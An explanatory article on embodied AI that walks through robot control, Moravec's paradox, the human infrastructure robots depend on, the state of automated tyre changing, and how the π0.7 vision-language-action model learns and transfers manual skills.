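# What robots and driverless vehicles can do without human infrastructure, and how physical limits bear on AI risk

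## What does a robot need besides software?

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a car or a drone. It has advanced more slowly than AI that works only on computers. Software now beats most people at many desk tasks, while robots still fail at ordinary manual work in places that nobody has prepared for them. This gap affects how soon machines could take over physical jobs. It also affects the risks of AI, because an AI system without capable machines of its own relies on people to build, power and repair its hardware.

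The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), the usual source of definitions in robotics, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Software provides the programming and much of the autonomy. The mechanism has to come from a factory, and it needs a surface to work on, a source of energy and someone to fix it.

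### The control loop

A robot that reacts to its surroundings, such as a one-armed robot picking up a cup from a kitchen table, works in a loop. It senses, estimates the state of things, decides on a movement, moves, and senses again, many times a second.

The robot starts with sensor readings. Internal sensors measure the robot itself, for example the angle of each joint, and external sensors, such as cameras and touch pads, measure its surroundings. The camera produces a grid of coloured dots, and the software has to work out which dots belong to the cup, where the cup is and which way its handle points. Describing the cup's place in space takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Each corresponds to a degree of freedom, which is one independent way a thing can move. ISO (2025), a draft revision of the vocabulary, uses the term only for these six, but engineers commonly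 apply it to mechanisms too, counting one for every independent movement of a joint. Counted that way, the human hand has roughly two dozen, as the technology writer Steve Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

Next the robot needs a place to grip, a path for the arm that misses the sugar bowl, and joint angles that will put the hand where it should go. Engineers call calculating these angles inverse kinematics. In many recent robots, a trained neural network chooses the movements. Roboticists call the network's rule for turning sensor readings into actions a policy. Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. These models combine the estimating and the deciding in one piece of software. Google DeepMind introduced them in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots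 Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026).

To move its arm, a robot needs an actuator at each powered joint. An actuator is a motor with gears and sensors that turns electrical energy into motion. The arm also needs an end effector at its tip, which may be a hand, a gripper or a tool. A robot handling a cup would probably use a gripper, while one on a car assembly line may use a welding gun.

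As the fingers close, they hide the cup from the camera, and the robot has to go by force and touch. Suppose the estimate of the cup's position was wrong by five millimetres. Roboticists have had a remedy for over forty years: they program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber tied it to its target. In one direction, the force is

F = k(x_target − x) − bv

where k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, x the hand's position, v its speed and b the strength of the damping. With a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre (the numbers are only illustrative), a five-millimetre error presses on the cup with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and over it goes. With a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre the same error presses with one newton. But a soft arm also sags when it lifts a full cup, so the right stiffness depends on the object and the moment. Scott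 Kuindersma, a roboticist who spent years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that the classical methods work only with a lot of prior knowledge about the robot, the task and the surroundings. A factory can supply that knowledge. A stranger's kitchen can't.

A robot needs to look again after it moves, because the same movement can have different results. *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (Popular Science, 2024) gives an example from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. When a robot repeatedly pushes a bottle across a table with the same force and in the same way, the bottle ends up somewhere slightly different each time. This is partly because of the microscopic surface of the table, which no camera on the robot can measure.

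### Mistakes that stay made

Suppose a language model solves a type of programming problem half the time, and an automatic test can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of producing at least one correct answer. The failed attempts use a little electricity and have no lasting physical effects.

When a robot drops a car wheel, the wheel may roll into a ditch or land on the robot's foot, leaving the robot in a worse position for its second attempt. Falls are worse still, and Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports that Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

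A robot's hardware affects how it can learn as well as how it works. Learning by trial and error involves many failures, and Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" when it fails. Kim's solution was a springier actuator that survives knocks. The other solution is to practise in simulation, where falls do no damage and training runs thousands of times faster. However, robots perform skills learned in simulation less well when they have to deal with real friction, soft materials and odd lighting, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

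A deleted database or a completed bank transfer can be as final as a broken axle, and a robot that drops a towel can usually pick it up again. Still, software developers can mostly choose to work where a failed attempt does no damage and can be repeated, an option that isn't available for a robot on a job.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a program for a robot that fetches cups. If the robot came to a closed door it could not open, it repeated "knock knock" until somebody let it in. The book also describes what is now called Moravec's paradox, that it is relatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, and perhaps impossible, to make a machine that sees and moves about as well as a one-year-old child.

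His explanation was evolutionary. The large sensory and motor regions of the human brain encode a billion years of experience in surviving in the world, and we use them so well that we don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard because we are bad at it. In a later article, Moravec wrote that a person doing longhand arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same brain rewired as arithmetic circuits would be a million times as fast as a computer doing a million instructions a second.

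A skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain why it is hard for machines. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that being better at the skill must also have improved survival and reproduction, so that selection kept acting on it. He also points out that evolution cannot have written the skills directly into the brain, because the genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, while the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes by his estimate. Instead, evolution produced a brain that is good at learning and then trains for years.

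On this account, machines should take over abstract reasoning before work that needs dexterity. Erdil expected AI to automate much of mathematics, research and software engineering before it could replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. The distinction depends on how much perception and motor skill a job needs, and little on whether the worker must be present. Erdil does not count teaching and pharmacy among the dexterous jobs, though both are mostly done in person.

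The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox deserves much less trust. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argued that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those tasks out creates a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if there is none across all tasks.

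His better argument for forecasters concerns computer vision, which used to be a standard example of a skill that is easy for people and hard for machines. Then, around 2012, machines rapidly got much better at recognising objects. The scientific ideas behind the jump largely existed before Moravec's book came out, and the main thing missing was the use of graphics chips. So the paradox gives a rough order in which machines acquire skills but not the dates, since a skill can stay out of reach for thirty years and then arrive in two. Moravec himself never thought the difficulty was permanent. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to bring robots with the senses and movements of a reptile within about a decade.

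The paradox still describes the present fairly well. By the end of 2024 many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which Erdil notes no human can do. Newman wrote in September 2026 that nearly all the visible progress since then had come in work done inside a computer. Earlier that year Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their best-known humanoids, Atlas and Digit, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either. A robot can usually manage a particular door, but the question was about any door. Robots are also improving in unfamiliar places. The Californian company Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes new to them, though Gulf News, in *Robot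 walks into 30 stranger homes*, describes the result as not yet peer-reviewed.

### Kinds of robot

A fixed industrial robot is a programmable arm bolted in place. About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to an industry count in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Such an arm is reliable mostly because its surroundings are controlled. Parts arrive in the same place every time, and a fence can keep people away, so the robot has very little to estimate.

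A mobile robot travels under its own control, on wheels, tracks or legs. It has to work out where it is as well as where the objects around it are. If it also has an arm and is reaching for a cup, any error in its estimate of its own position adds to the error in its estimate of the cup's position.

ISO describes a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human, but companies also use the word for machines with a torso, a head and two arms on a wheeled base. The commercial case for the human shape is that doors, stairs, tools and kitchens are built for people. A robot on wheels loses part of that advantage. Newman notes that it can carry more weight and is less likely to fall, but it can't step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard, and it generally can't climb stairs.

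Driverless vehicles are mobile robots, but their progress is weak evidence about how well robots can handle objects. A vehicle has to avoid touching anything except the road, while manipulation, the roboticists' term for picking up, turning and fastening things, requires contact. Homes and building sites also vary far more than highways do, as Scientific American points out when comparing humanoids with cars.

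### Who controls the machine

At a Tesla event in 2024, humanoid robots mixed drinks and chatted with guests while Tesla workers nearby operated them, according to Popular Science. A video of a robot doing such tasks may therefore show a human operator's skill.

Teleoperation means a distant person controls the robot's movements in real time. Bomb disposal and some surgery work this way. Under the ISO vocabulary, a remotely operated arm with no autonomy is a "robotic device" rather than a robot. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or permission, but the machine controls its own movements.

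SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) uses an example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A driverless car comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. That person may steer the car past with live video and a joystick, which is remote driving, a form of teleoperation, or send instructions for the car to carry out, which is remote assistance. The distinction affects the car's rating on SAE's scale from 0 to 5 (Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021). The remotely driven car is Level 3, a system that may need a human to take over. The remotely assisted car is Level 4, which means it does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which its maker approves it) and can bring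 itself to a safe stop.

European rules set a similar limit. According to the French transport directorate, DGITM (2024), a 2022 EU regulation bars the remote operator of a fully automated vehicle from driving it. The British standards body, BSI (2023), also excludes urgent safety interventions from remote assistance. This works because a car in trouble can usually stop and wait for advice, but a two-legged robot halfway down a staircase has to keep its balance while it waits.

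ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a robot can be autonomous at some tasks but not others. A robot vacuum cleaner vacuums autonomously, but its owner still empties the bin, untangles the brush and pays for its electricity.

### Three layers of human infrastructure

That owner's chores are part of human infrastructure, which is everything people provide that a machine relies on. It has three layers: the built environment, the people who supervise and repair machines, and the suppliers of power, parts and networks.

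The built environment includes roads, floors, ramps, shelves, lane markings and maps. Some of it exists for people but also suits machines, and some is installed for the machines. According to Market Business News, BMW added safety barriers and partitions when it tested a Figure humanoid at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding. An unprepared setting is one where nobody has done such work.

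Robots need supervision and repair from remote operators, technicians, cleaners and whoever stands them up after a fall. The company 1X is selling a home humanoid, NEO, with only basic autonomy, and lets owners book a remote expert to supervise the chores the robot can't yet do. An intervention is any occasion on which a person must help, correct, rescue or restart a machine. The number of hours between interventions is a better measure of a robot's independence than its best performance.

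Of a robot's needs, supply extends furthest beyond the machine itself and is the easiest to overlook. BMW also had to improve the 5G coverage in its plant. UBTECH's Walker S2, a factory humanoid, can swap its own battery, which saves a human from doing it. But it still depends on a charger, a grid to power the charger, and a factory to make replacements for worn-out batteries.

How soon a robot stops working depends on which layer it loses. Without the built environment it may fail immediately, while without people it can keep working until the first fault it can't clear. Without suppliers it runs until its battery is empty or, if it has its own source of power, until a part wears out and nobody has a replacement in stock. A machine can also do without one layer while relying heavily on the others. For example, a robot that crosses a trackless hillside on its own may have an operator on the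 radio and a van with spare batteries waiting at the bottom.

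## What would it take for a robot to change a tyre at the roadside?

A driver who has a puncture and carries a spare replaces the whole wheel, flat tyre included. This needs only a jack, a wrench and the spare, and plenty of drivers manage it without training. Changing only the tyre means prising it off the metal rim, working a new one on, inflating it, and fixing small weights to the rim so that the wheel spins without shaking. Garages have machines for this, and few people attempt it at the roadside.

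By 2023, software could list most of the steps. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), the language model GPT-4 turned plain descriptions of the job into formal actions, each with the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes that follow. GPT-4's version requires the hub, the part of the axle that carries the wheel, to be jacked up and unfastened before the robot takes the wheel off. It wrongly left out the need for a pump to inflate a wheel. But jacking up the hub, a single step in such a plan, takes several minutes of work on a car.

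### Raising the car

A driver first has to decide whether the ground will hold a jack. One corner of a 1,500 kg car puts roughly 4,000 newtons on the jack. (The unsourced figures for cars and robots here and below are only illustrative.) If the jack's foot is ten centimetres square, it presses on the ground with about 400 kilopascals, some twenty times the pressure under the shoes of a person standing still, so wet grass that holds a person can give way under a jack. A driver looks at the surface, tests it with a heel and perhaps lays a board on it. A robot's cameras show the grass but not the mud underneath, so the robot would have to push on the ground too. It would also have to notice a slope, wedge the other wheels, and judge whether it has room to work beside the traffic.

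Then it has to find the jacking point, a reinforced spot under the edge of the car that is often no wider than a hand. A jack placed a few centimetres away can slip or crumple the bodywork. The jacking point's position varies between models, and dirt may cover it on an old car. A person usually finds it by crouching, looking along the sill and feeling for a notch.

The driver next loosens the nuts while the tyre is still on the road, because its grip stops the wheel from turning. Suppose a mechanic tightened them to 120 newton metres, an ordinary setting for a family car. Torque is force times distance, so a wrench 40 cm long needs 300 newtons of force to match that. If rust doubles the torque needed to loosen them, the force rises to 600 newtons, the weight of a 60 kg person. Drivers deal with this by standing on the wrench. When a robot pushes down on the wrench with 600 newtons, the wrench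 pushes it up just as hard, so a 60 kg robot would have no weight left on its feet.

A powered impact wrench avoids most of this problem because it turns the nut with a rapid series of blows, and little of the torque reaches whatever is holding the tool. It doesn't help if the socket no longer fits the nut. The Daily Dot describes a known fault in some Ford wheel nuts, which swell until they are hard or impossible to remove. Other cars have a locking nut that opens only with its own key, which may be anywhere in the car. Somebody also has to judge when to stop forcing a nut, since the stud can snap and would then need repair.

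Once the nuts are loose, the robot can jack up the car. It has to watch for the car leaning or the jack sinking, and it has to lift the car higher than it would to remove the flat tyre, because the inflated spare needs more room.

### Handling the wheel

Once the nuts are off, the robot has to pull the wheel free. If the wheel has rusted to the hub, this may take a few kicks, and kicking too hard can knock the car off the jack.

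Holding the wheel loads the shoulder. For a 20 kg wheel held 0.6 m in front of it, the torque is

20 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 118 N·m

before counting the arm. An arm that weighs 5 kg, with its centre halfway along, adds about 15 N·m. So the shoulder needs about as much torque as the wrench puts on a wheel nut, and it has to keep supplying it for as long as the robot holds the wheel, while the nut needs it for a moment. Two arms can share the load. Vans are worse: in Fleet Maintenance's *Tired of tire service?*, an engineer puts each wheel and tyre of a Ford Transit at nearly 80 lb, or about 36 kg. At the same distance that comes to more than 210 N·m.

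A humanoid's rated payload isn't enough to tell whether it can handle the wheel, because the rating is only a weight, and the load on the robot's joints and its balance also depend on how far out it holds the wheel. If a 70 kg robot holds the 20 kg wheel 0.6 m in front of its feet, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 13 cm. With the Transit wheel it moves by 20 cm, and the robot must lean back or topple. People avoid most of this by keeping the wheel against their knees, or by rolling it to the hub and levering it up with a foot.

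Next the robot has to fit the holes in the wheel over the studs on the hub. If a 12 mm stud goes through a 14 mm hole, it has one millimetre of play all round. With the studs in a circle 11 cm across, turning the wheel by one degree uses that up. *Case Study* (2023), an article promoting the camera used by the wheel-changing company RoboTire, gives similar requirements, with position accurate to a millimetre or better and angle to a fraction of a degree. It also lists shiny wheel nuts among the hardest things for an industrial 3D camera to capture. Many cars use bolts instead of studs, so the wheel has nothing to hang on and someone has to hold it in line until the first bolt is in.

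Drivers then put the nuts back on, starting them by hand because a nut that goes on at a slight angle cuts across the thread, and a powered wrench will force it on anyway and ruin the stud. A person often turns the nut backwards until it drops a little as the threads meet, then turns it forwards and feels whether it runs freely. The drop is only about a millimetre and the fingers hide it from view, so a robot would have to detect it by force or touch.

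The rest is easier for a machine. The driver tightens the nuts a little at a time in a criss-cross order so that the wheel sits flat, then lowers the car and tightens them fully. A robot can follow this order exactly and measure the torque as it tightens each nut.

Raw strength is a small part of the job, because the jack lifts the car and the impact wrench turns the nuts. A robot would still need to carry the wheel, but much of the remaining difficulty is in judging the ground, dealing with damaged nuts and starting the nuts on their threads.

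### Three machines in workshops

Three American companies have built machines that do part of this work in garages. All the times below are the companies' own claims.

RoboTire, founded in 2018, put its first machine into a Discount Tire shop in Arizona in 2022. *RoboTire installs its first system at Discount Tire* (Wessling, 2022) said the machine would remove, lift and refit the wheels, while technicians oversaw it, checked the pressures and did the balancing. Fox News' *AI-powered RoboTire can change 4 tires twice as fast as a human* describes how cameras and software found the nuts and guided robot arms to undo them, and how a separate machine made by Hunter swapped the tyres. The claimed time for four tyres was under 25 minutes in Wessling's report and under 20 in *Case Study*. Fox News called this two to three times faster than a person, while *Case Study*, a source with an interest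 in promoting the machine, called it "very comparable" to a person.

In a comment on Wessling's article, a reader who said he had worked at Discount Tire for almost three years expected trouble with swollen nuts, corroded studs and rust on the hubs. He guessed that the shop might use the machine only for nearly new cars. RoboTire filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) in January 2024, before it could show whether he was right (Modern Tire Dealer, *RoboTire Files For Bankruptcy*, 2024). About three months earlier, its founder had announced the fifth working installation, according to The Robot Report (2024). A young hardware company can run out of money for many reasons, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about the technology.

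PitPro Automation, in San Francisco, also removes whole wheels. Its machine combines an ordinary garage lift with two robots that travel on rails along the sides of the vehicle. They undo the nuts, take off the wheels, fit new ones from a carousel and tighten the nuts, according to the company to within 1% of the vehicle maker's specified torque. A person still controls the lift and positions the jacks, Fleet Maintenance reports, although PitPro's launch announcement called the system fully automated. The announcement also claimed that it could change four wheels in under 15 minutes. The wheels on the carousel come pre-loaded, according to Fleet Maintenance, so someone has already put the tyres on them. The machine can detect a broken or stripped nut, but that doesn't mean it can remove one. PitPro has now installed its first system in a Calgary tyre shop, according to Entrepreneur's *Tire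 Shops Are Losing Workers Due to 'Backbreaking' Labor*, and wants to sell to chains because their shops have more standardised layouts.

Automated Tire, a Massachusetts company, unveiled SmartBay, a tyre-changing machine, in May 2026. It changes the tyre on its rim while the wheel stays bolted to the car. The machine approaches from underneath and works on the front or rear pair of tyres at once. According to *Automated Tire decloaks with new autonomous tire-changing SmartBay* (Oitzman, 2026), leaving the wheel nuts alone cuts out the largest part of the labour cost.

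Press reports disagree about whether SmartBay needs an operator. Kundu, in *This robot changes tires faster than any mechanic*, writes that it needs no human intervention, though the same article describes one technician managing three bays. The company's chief executive, Andy Chalofsky, told Fox News that the machine works with "only light-touch oversight from an operator". Oitzman, who also spoke to Chalofsky, calls this first version semi-automated and lists the operator's jobs: taking away the old tyre, positioning the new one, connecting the air line and attaching the balancing weights. Chalofsky told Oitzman that a future version might automate the whole process.

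The claimed speed depends on that operator. Axios' *AI robot can change your tires in half the time* (2026) reports the company's figures of 30 minutes for a car that takes a person 75, and up to 24 tyres an hour for one technician with three bays. That is six cars an hour, which leaves the technician ten minutes per car, or two and a half per tyre, for everything on Oitzman's list. Any delay in one bay holds up the others. Centrum.cz's *Robot SmartBay přezouvá pneumatiky, aniž by povolil jediný šroub* (2026) gives the maker's time as about 45 minutes and describes 30 as still a prospect. At 45 minutes, the three bays would turn out 16 tyres an hour. The Czech article also notes that nobody has published independent reliability tests, error rates or a list of installations, which a shop paying $4,900 a month would want to see.

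The machines' times can't be used to rank them because they cover different jobs. PitPro's 15 minutes covers exchanging wheels that already have their tyres on, while SmartBay's 30 minutes covers fitting tyres and balancing them. The companies also compare themselves with different human times. PitPro puts the traditional method at one and a half to four hours, and Automated Tire puts it at 75 minutes.

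The designers of all these machines changed the task and the place until most of the roadside steps disappeared. In a workshop, the robot doesn't have to check whether the ground will hold. A lift replaces the jack, and with PitPro's machine a technician positions the lift. PitPro also limits the vehicles to vans and pickups under 14,000 lb. Its head of engineering, Gui Cavalcanti, told Fleet Maintenance that a robot can get "really, really good" at a "de-scoped, constrained problem set", such as a fleet of similar vehicles. SmartBay goes furthest by removing the nuts from the job. In mining, fitting a wheel to a large vehicle takes at least two workers with heavy machines. *Development of a Robotic System for Automatic Wheel Removal and Fitting* (2019) proposes a robot for that job, also for use in an industrial setting.

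PitPro's machine is well engineered, but it doesn't help a driver stranded at the roadside. The largest version is about 4.6 m wide and 10.7 m long, anchors to the floor and runs on a 208- or 240-volt supply. A car with a flat tyre would have to travel to the machine, probably on a recovery truck, and the truck's driver could fit the spare at the roadside instead.

### Attempts without the workshop

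There is no known public demonstration of a robot changing a car's wheel outside a prepared bay, though one may exist. The closest known case took place in a laboratory more than a decade ago.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding software meant to let robots handle objects in unstructured settings, with people giving only task-level instructions such as "Screw in the bolt", according to Design World's *Have Two Arms, Will Work* (2013). *Model-based autonomous system for performing dexterous, human-level manipulation tasks* (Hudson, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) programmed a two-armed robot for one of the tests, changing a wheel with a battery-powered impact driver made for people. The robot faced a table with the tools and parts on or near it. It had to pick up the driver, remove four nuts, lift the wheel off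 with both hands, set it down and put on another. It didn't have to jack up a car.

The robot needed help because its hand could end up about five centimetres from the point that the cameras had picked out, some fifty times the play calculated above for the stud holes. The programmers gave it exact 3D models of the objects, and the tip of the driver was red so that the cameras could follow it. The software corrected the error by tracking the tip as it moved and by detecting contact.

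JPL sent the software to a DARPA site, where testers ran it on another copy of the robot. It removed the nuts and the wheel in three runs out of five, though five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate. In both failures, shadows and unfamiliar lighting made the software lose track of the red tip while it was checking that the driver was on a nut. When the robot moved away to recover, the driver jammed on the nut, and a safety limit stopped the robot until a person reset it. In earlier tests of short single tasks, JPL's software had succeeded 67 times out of 72. Small risks of failure accumulated over the longer job, partly because the robot had no dependable way to check that each step had worked.

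After the DARPA test, JPL made the software stricter about rejecting doubtful detections and ran the job five times in its own laboratory. In two of the runs, the tool for turning the nuts lay at an awkward angle, and the robot correctly determined that it had to pick the tool up, put it down differently and grasp it again. Based on the average times from the five runs, removing one wheel and fitting another would take a little over seven minutes if every nut took as long as the first.

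The robot never put the nuts back by itself because its three-fingered hands could not pick them up and start them on the threads. DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, said the step was still too difficult, according to Popular Science's *Low-Cost Robot Hand Can (Almost) Change A Tire* (2013). Newer hands could do it when a person controlled them remotely, so the missing part was then software that could do what the operator did.

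Robots have since got much better at fitting nuts. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) gives results from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, which has been training a humanoid in its electric vehicle factory. At one workstation the robot fitted self-tapping nuts without help for three hours, taking 76 seconds per cycle and succeeding 90.2% of the time, or about 14 failures in 142 cycles. By July 2026 Xiaomi had reported a 98% success rate on a version of the task with nuts on both sides.

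The company reported these numbers itself, from one station in a factory it controls. Even so, a humanoid now does something close to the step that the JPL robot failed at in 2013, and does it for hours without a human operator. But the factory supplies new, clean nuts of a known size, while a robot at the roadside would have to start with the nuts already on the wheel, which may be rusted or badly fitted.

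## How do robots learn manual skills, and do the skills transfer?

JPL's programmers hand-coded their robot's wheel-changing skill, and the software could handle only the objects they had described. Many newer robots learn from recorded examples instead, which avoids most of that programming. But nobody can record examples in every kitchen or beside every road, so the method's value depends on transfer, meaning how well a skill works in a place, with an object or on a robot that the recordings did not include.

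### From camera images to movements

The main tool for teaching robots manual skills is the vision-language-action model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American company Physical Intelligence in unusual detail.

Suppose the model controls a robot with two arms in a kitchen. It receives images from a camera at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. It also receives the robot's joint positions and text giving the overall task ("clean the kitchen") and the current step ("open the fridge door"). From these it computes the next 50 movement commands, which researchers call an action chunk. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. A simple controller then drives each joint towards its target, using the same kind of spring-and-damper rule as the arm that reached for a cup in the first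 section.

The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. It does this two or three times a second. Discarding the later commands makes sense because they are based on images that are already out of date. If a cup slips, the next chunk can correct for it about half a second later.

Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and the arms keep moving in the meantime. The robot would jerk if the new chunk started from where the arms were when the cameras took the pictures. So the researchers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, which taught the model to continue smoothly from the current movement.

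Half a second is too slow to keep a two-legged robot upright. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's earlier humanoid model has three layers for this reason. A slow layer works out goals, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

### What the training rewards

π0.7 consists mainly of two networks. The larger one, the backbone, has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, so it could recognise a fridge and interpret the word "fridge" before it had any robot data. The smaller one, the action expert, has 860 million parameters. It reads the backbone's internal results and produces the movements, and its small size keeps the loop fast.

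The training objective is

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

where D is the set of recordings, a_{t:t+H} the chunk of movements that the robot made from time t onwards, o_{t−T:t} the recent images and joint positions, and C_t the prompt, which includes the instruction. θ stands for the network's parameters, and π_θ is the probability that the network gives to that chunk. In words, training adjusts the parameters until the recorded movements are as probable as possible, on average, given the images and the prompt at the time.

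This is imitation. Nothing in the formula measures whether the shirt ended up folded.

Imitation can go wrong when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose people reach round the left of a sugar bowl in half of the recordings and round the right in the other half. A network that predicts the average movement will send the hand straight into the bowl. The action expert avoids this by using flow matching. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into one plausible chunk, which goes either left or right. Flow matching works on an approximate lower bound for the probability in the formula, because the exact value is too hard to calculate.

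The researchers also keep the action expert's errors from changing the backbone during training. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting movements written as a code, much as a language model predicts words. They found that this made training more stable.

### Quality labels, memory and generated images

π0.7's training data include careful demonstrations by human operators, videos of people, material from the web and a great deal of mediocre robot work, including failures. (Robot data are scarce, so throwing any away is costly.) Plain imitation would copy the failures too. To prevent this, the company labels each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the places where the robot made a mistake. The labels form part of the prompt. When the robot goes to work, the prompt asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a time shorter than about 85% of the recordings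 of that task.

To test the labels, the researchers trained eight models on their data on folding T-shirts and shorts. Four used the labels and four didn't, and in each group one model was trained on the best 30% of the data, one on the best 50%, one on the best 80% and one on all of it. Adding the worse recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with them performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. This is good evidence that the labels help, because the comparison changed little else.

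The model's memory is short. For each camera, it can receive up to six earlier images, taken a second apart and compressed to take up no more room than one. In one test, the robot has to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder, and it needs the earlier images because a single image of the grinder doesn't show how many scoops have gone in. For longer jobs, a second network of the same kind receives a list of the steps so far and chooses the next ones. Physical Intelligence claims that its full memory system, published in March 2026, makes tasks of more than ten minutes possible.

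An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle. So another network, a 14-billion-parameter model originally trained to edit images, generates pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the step, one for each of three cameras. The action model then has the easier task of finding movements that lead from the current picture to the generated one. The pictures matter most when the instruction differs from what robots did in the recordings. Those robots had only moved food from the fridge to the microwave, and when the researchers asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical for success.

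Generating the pictures takes a lot of computing power, though. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four more H100s, and the robot needs a new set every four seconds or whenever the step changes. With all its features on, π0.7 needs about five data-centre chips for one robot, and somebody has to supply, power and connect them.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model had no specific training for that task, place or robot. In one such test, Ai and colleagues tested shirt folding on a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected its shirt-folding data on much smaller, lighter arms and had none from the UR5e. The training data did include the UR5e doing other jobs, so the model had to combine a familiar task with a familiar robot.

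Each trial began with a T-shirt lying flat on a table. The robot earned a point for each of three folds that came within five inches of the right line, and up to three more for the final result. A trial counted as a success only if the robot earned all six points.

For comparison, ten of the company's best operators tried the same task by teleoperation, with three attempts each. They averaged 375 hours' experience on various robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one and got no practice.

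The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and earned 90.9% of the points, while π0.7 succeeded in 80% and earned 85.6%. (Thirty attempts can't produce exactly 80.6%, so either the count or the percentage is slightly off.) The researchers call these results comparable, which seems right, but the samples are too small to show that the two are equal. The paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts for the model, but if it was also 30, a success rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%.

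The comparison also favors the robot more than it seems to, because the operators were remotely controlling heavy arms with imprecise grippers. Someone folding the shirt by hand would almost never fail. The operators would probably also have improved after a few more shirts.

Still, the model did more than replay its recordings. The small robot's operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 moved the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the longer arms better. If this holds for other skills, companies could collect data on cheap, light robots and use it on strong ones for heavy work such as handling wheels. But folding cotton takes hardly any force, so the test doesn't show that a skill which depends on force would transfer the same way.

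### The air fryer

Skills transfer less easily to a new task than to a new robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that one-sentence instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job, but did not quite finish.

The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). After several of these sessions, the researchers used the person's instructions to train the network that chooses the steps. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as it had with coaching, and nobody had to teleoperate it. This could make teaching a robot much cheaper, since far more people can explain how to use an air fryer than can steer two robot arms.

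The best-known number from this work comes from an interview. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Shi, one of the researchers, said that the success rate in an early air-fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent improving the wording of the instructions. The figures don't appear in the paper, and the reported remark doesn't include the number of trials.

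If it is accurate, the network could already produce the right movements, and the wording of its instructions kept it from doing so. But trying different wordings on the same air fryer and keeping the best one fits the instructions to that test, so the chosen wording might do worse on another air fryer. A robot working alone would also have nobody to spend half an hour trying out wordings.

It is also unclear how new the task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset from a different robot arm. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be certain which tasks are unseen. They argue that this matters little in practice, because a robot that can recombine old skills saves its owner from collecting new data whether or not the task is new.

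Their results suggest that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. When the researchers removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on short new tasks. Removing a random 20% had a much smaller effect.

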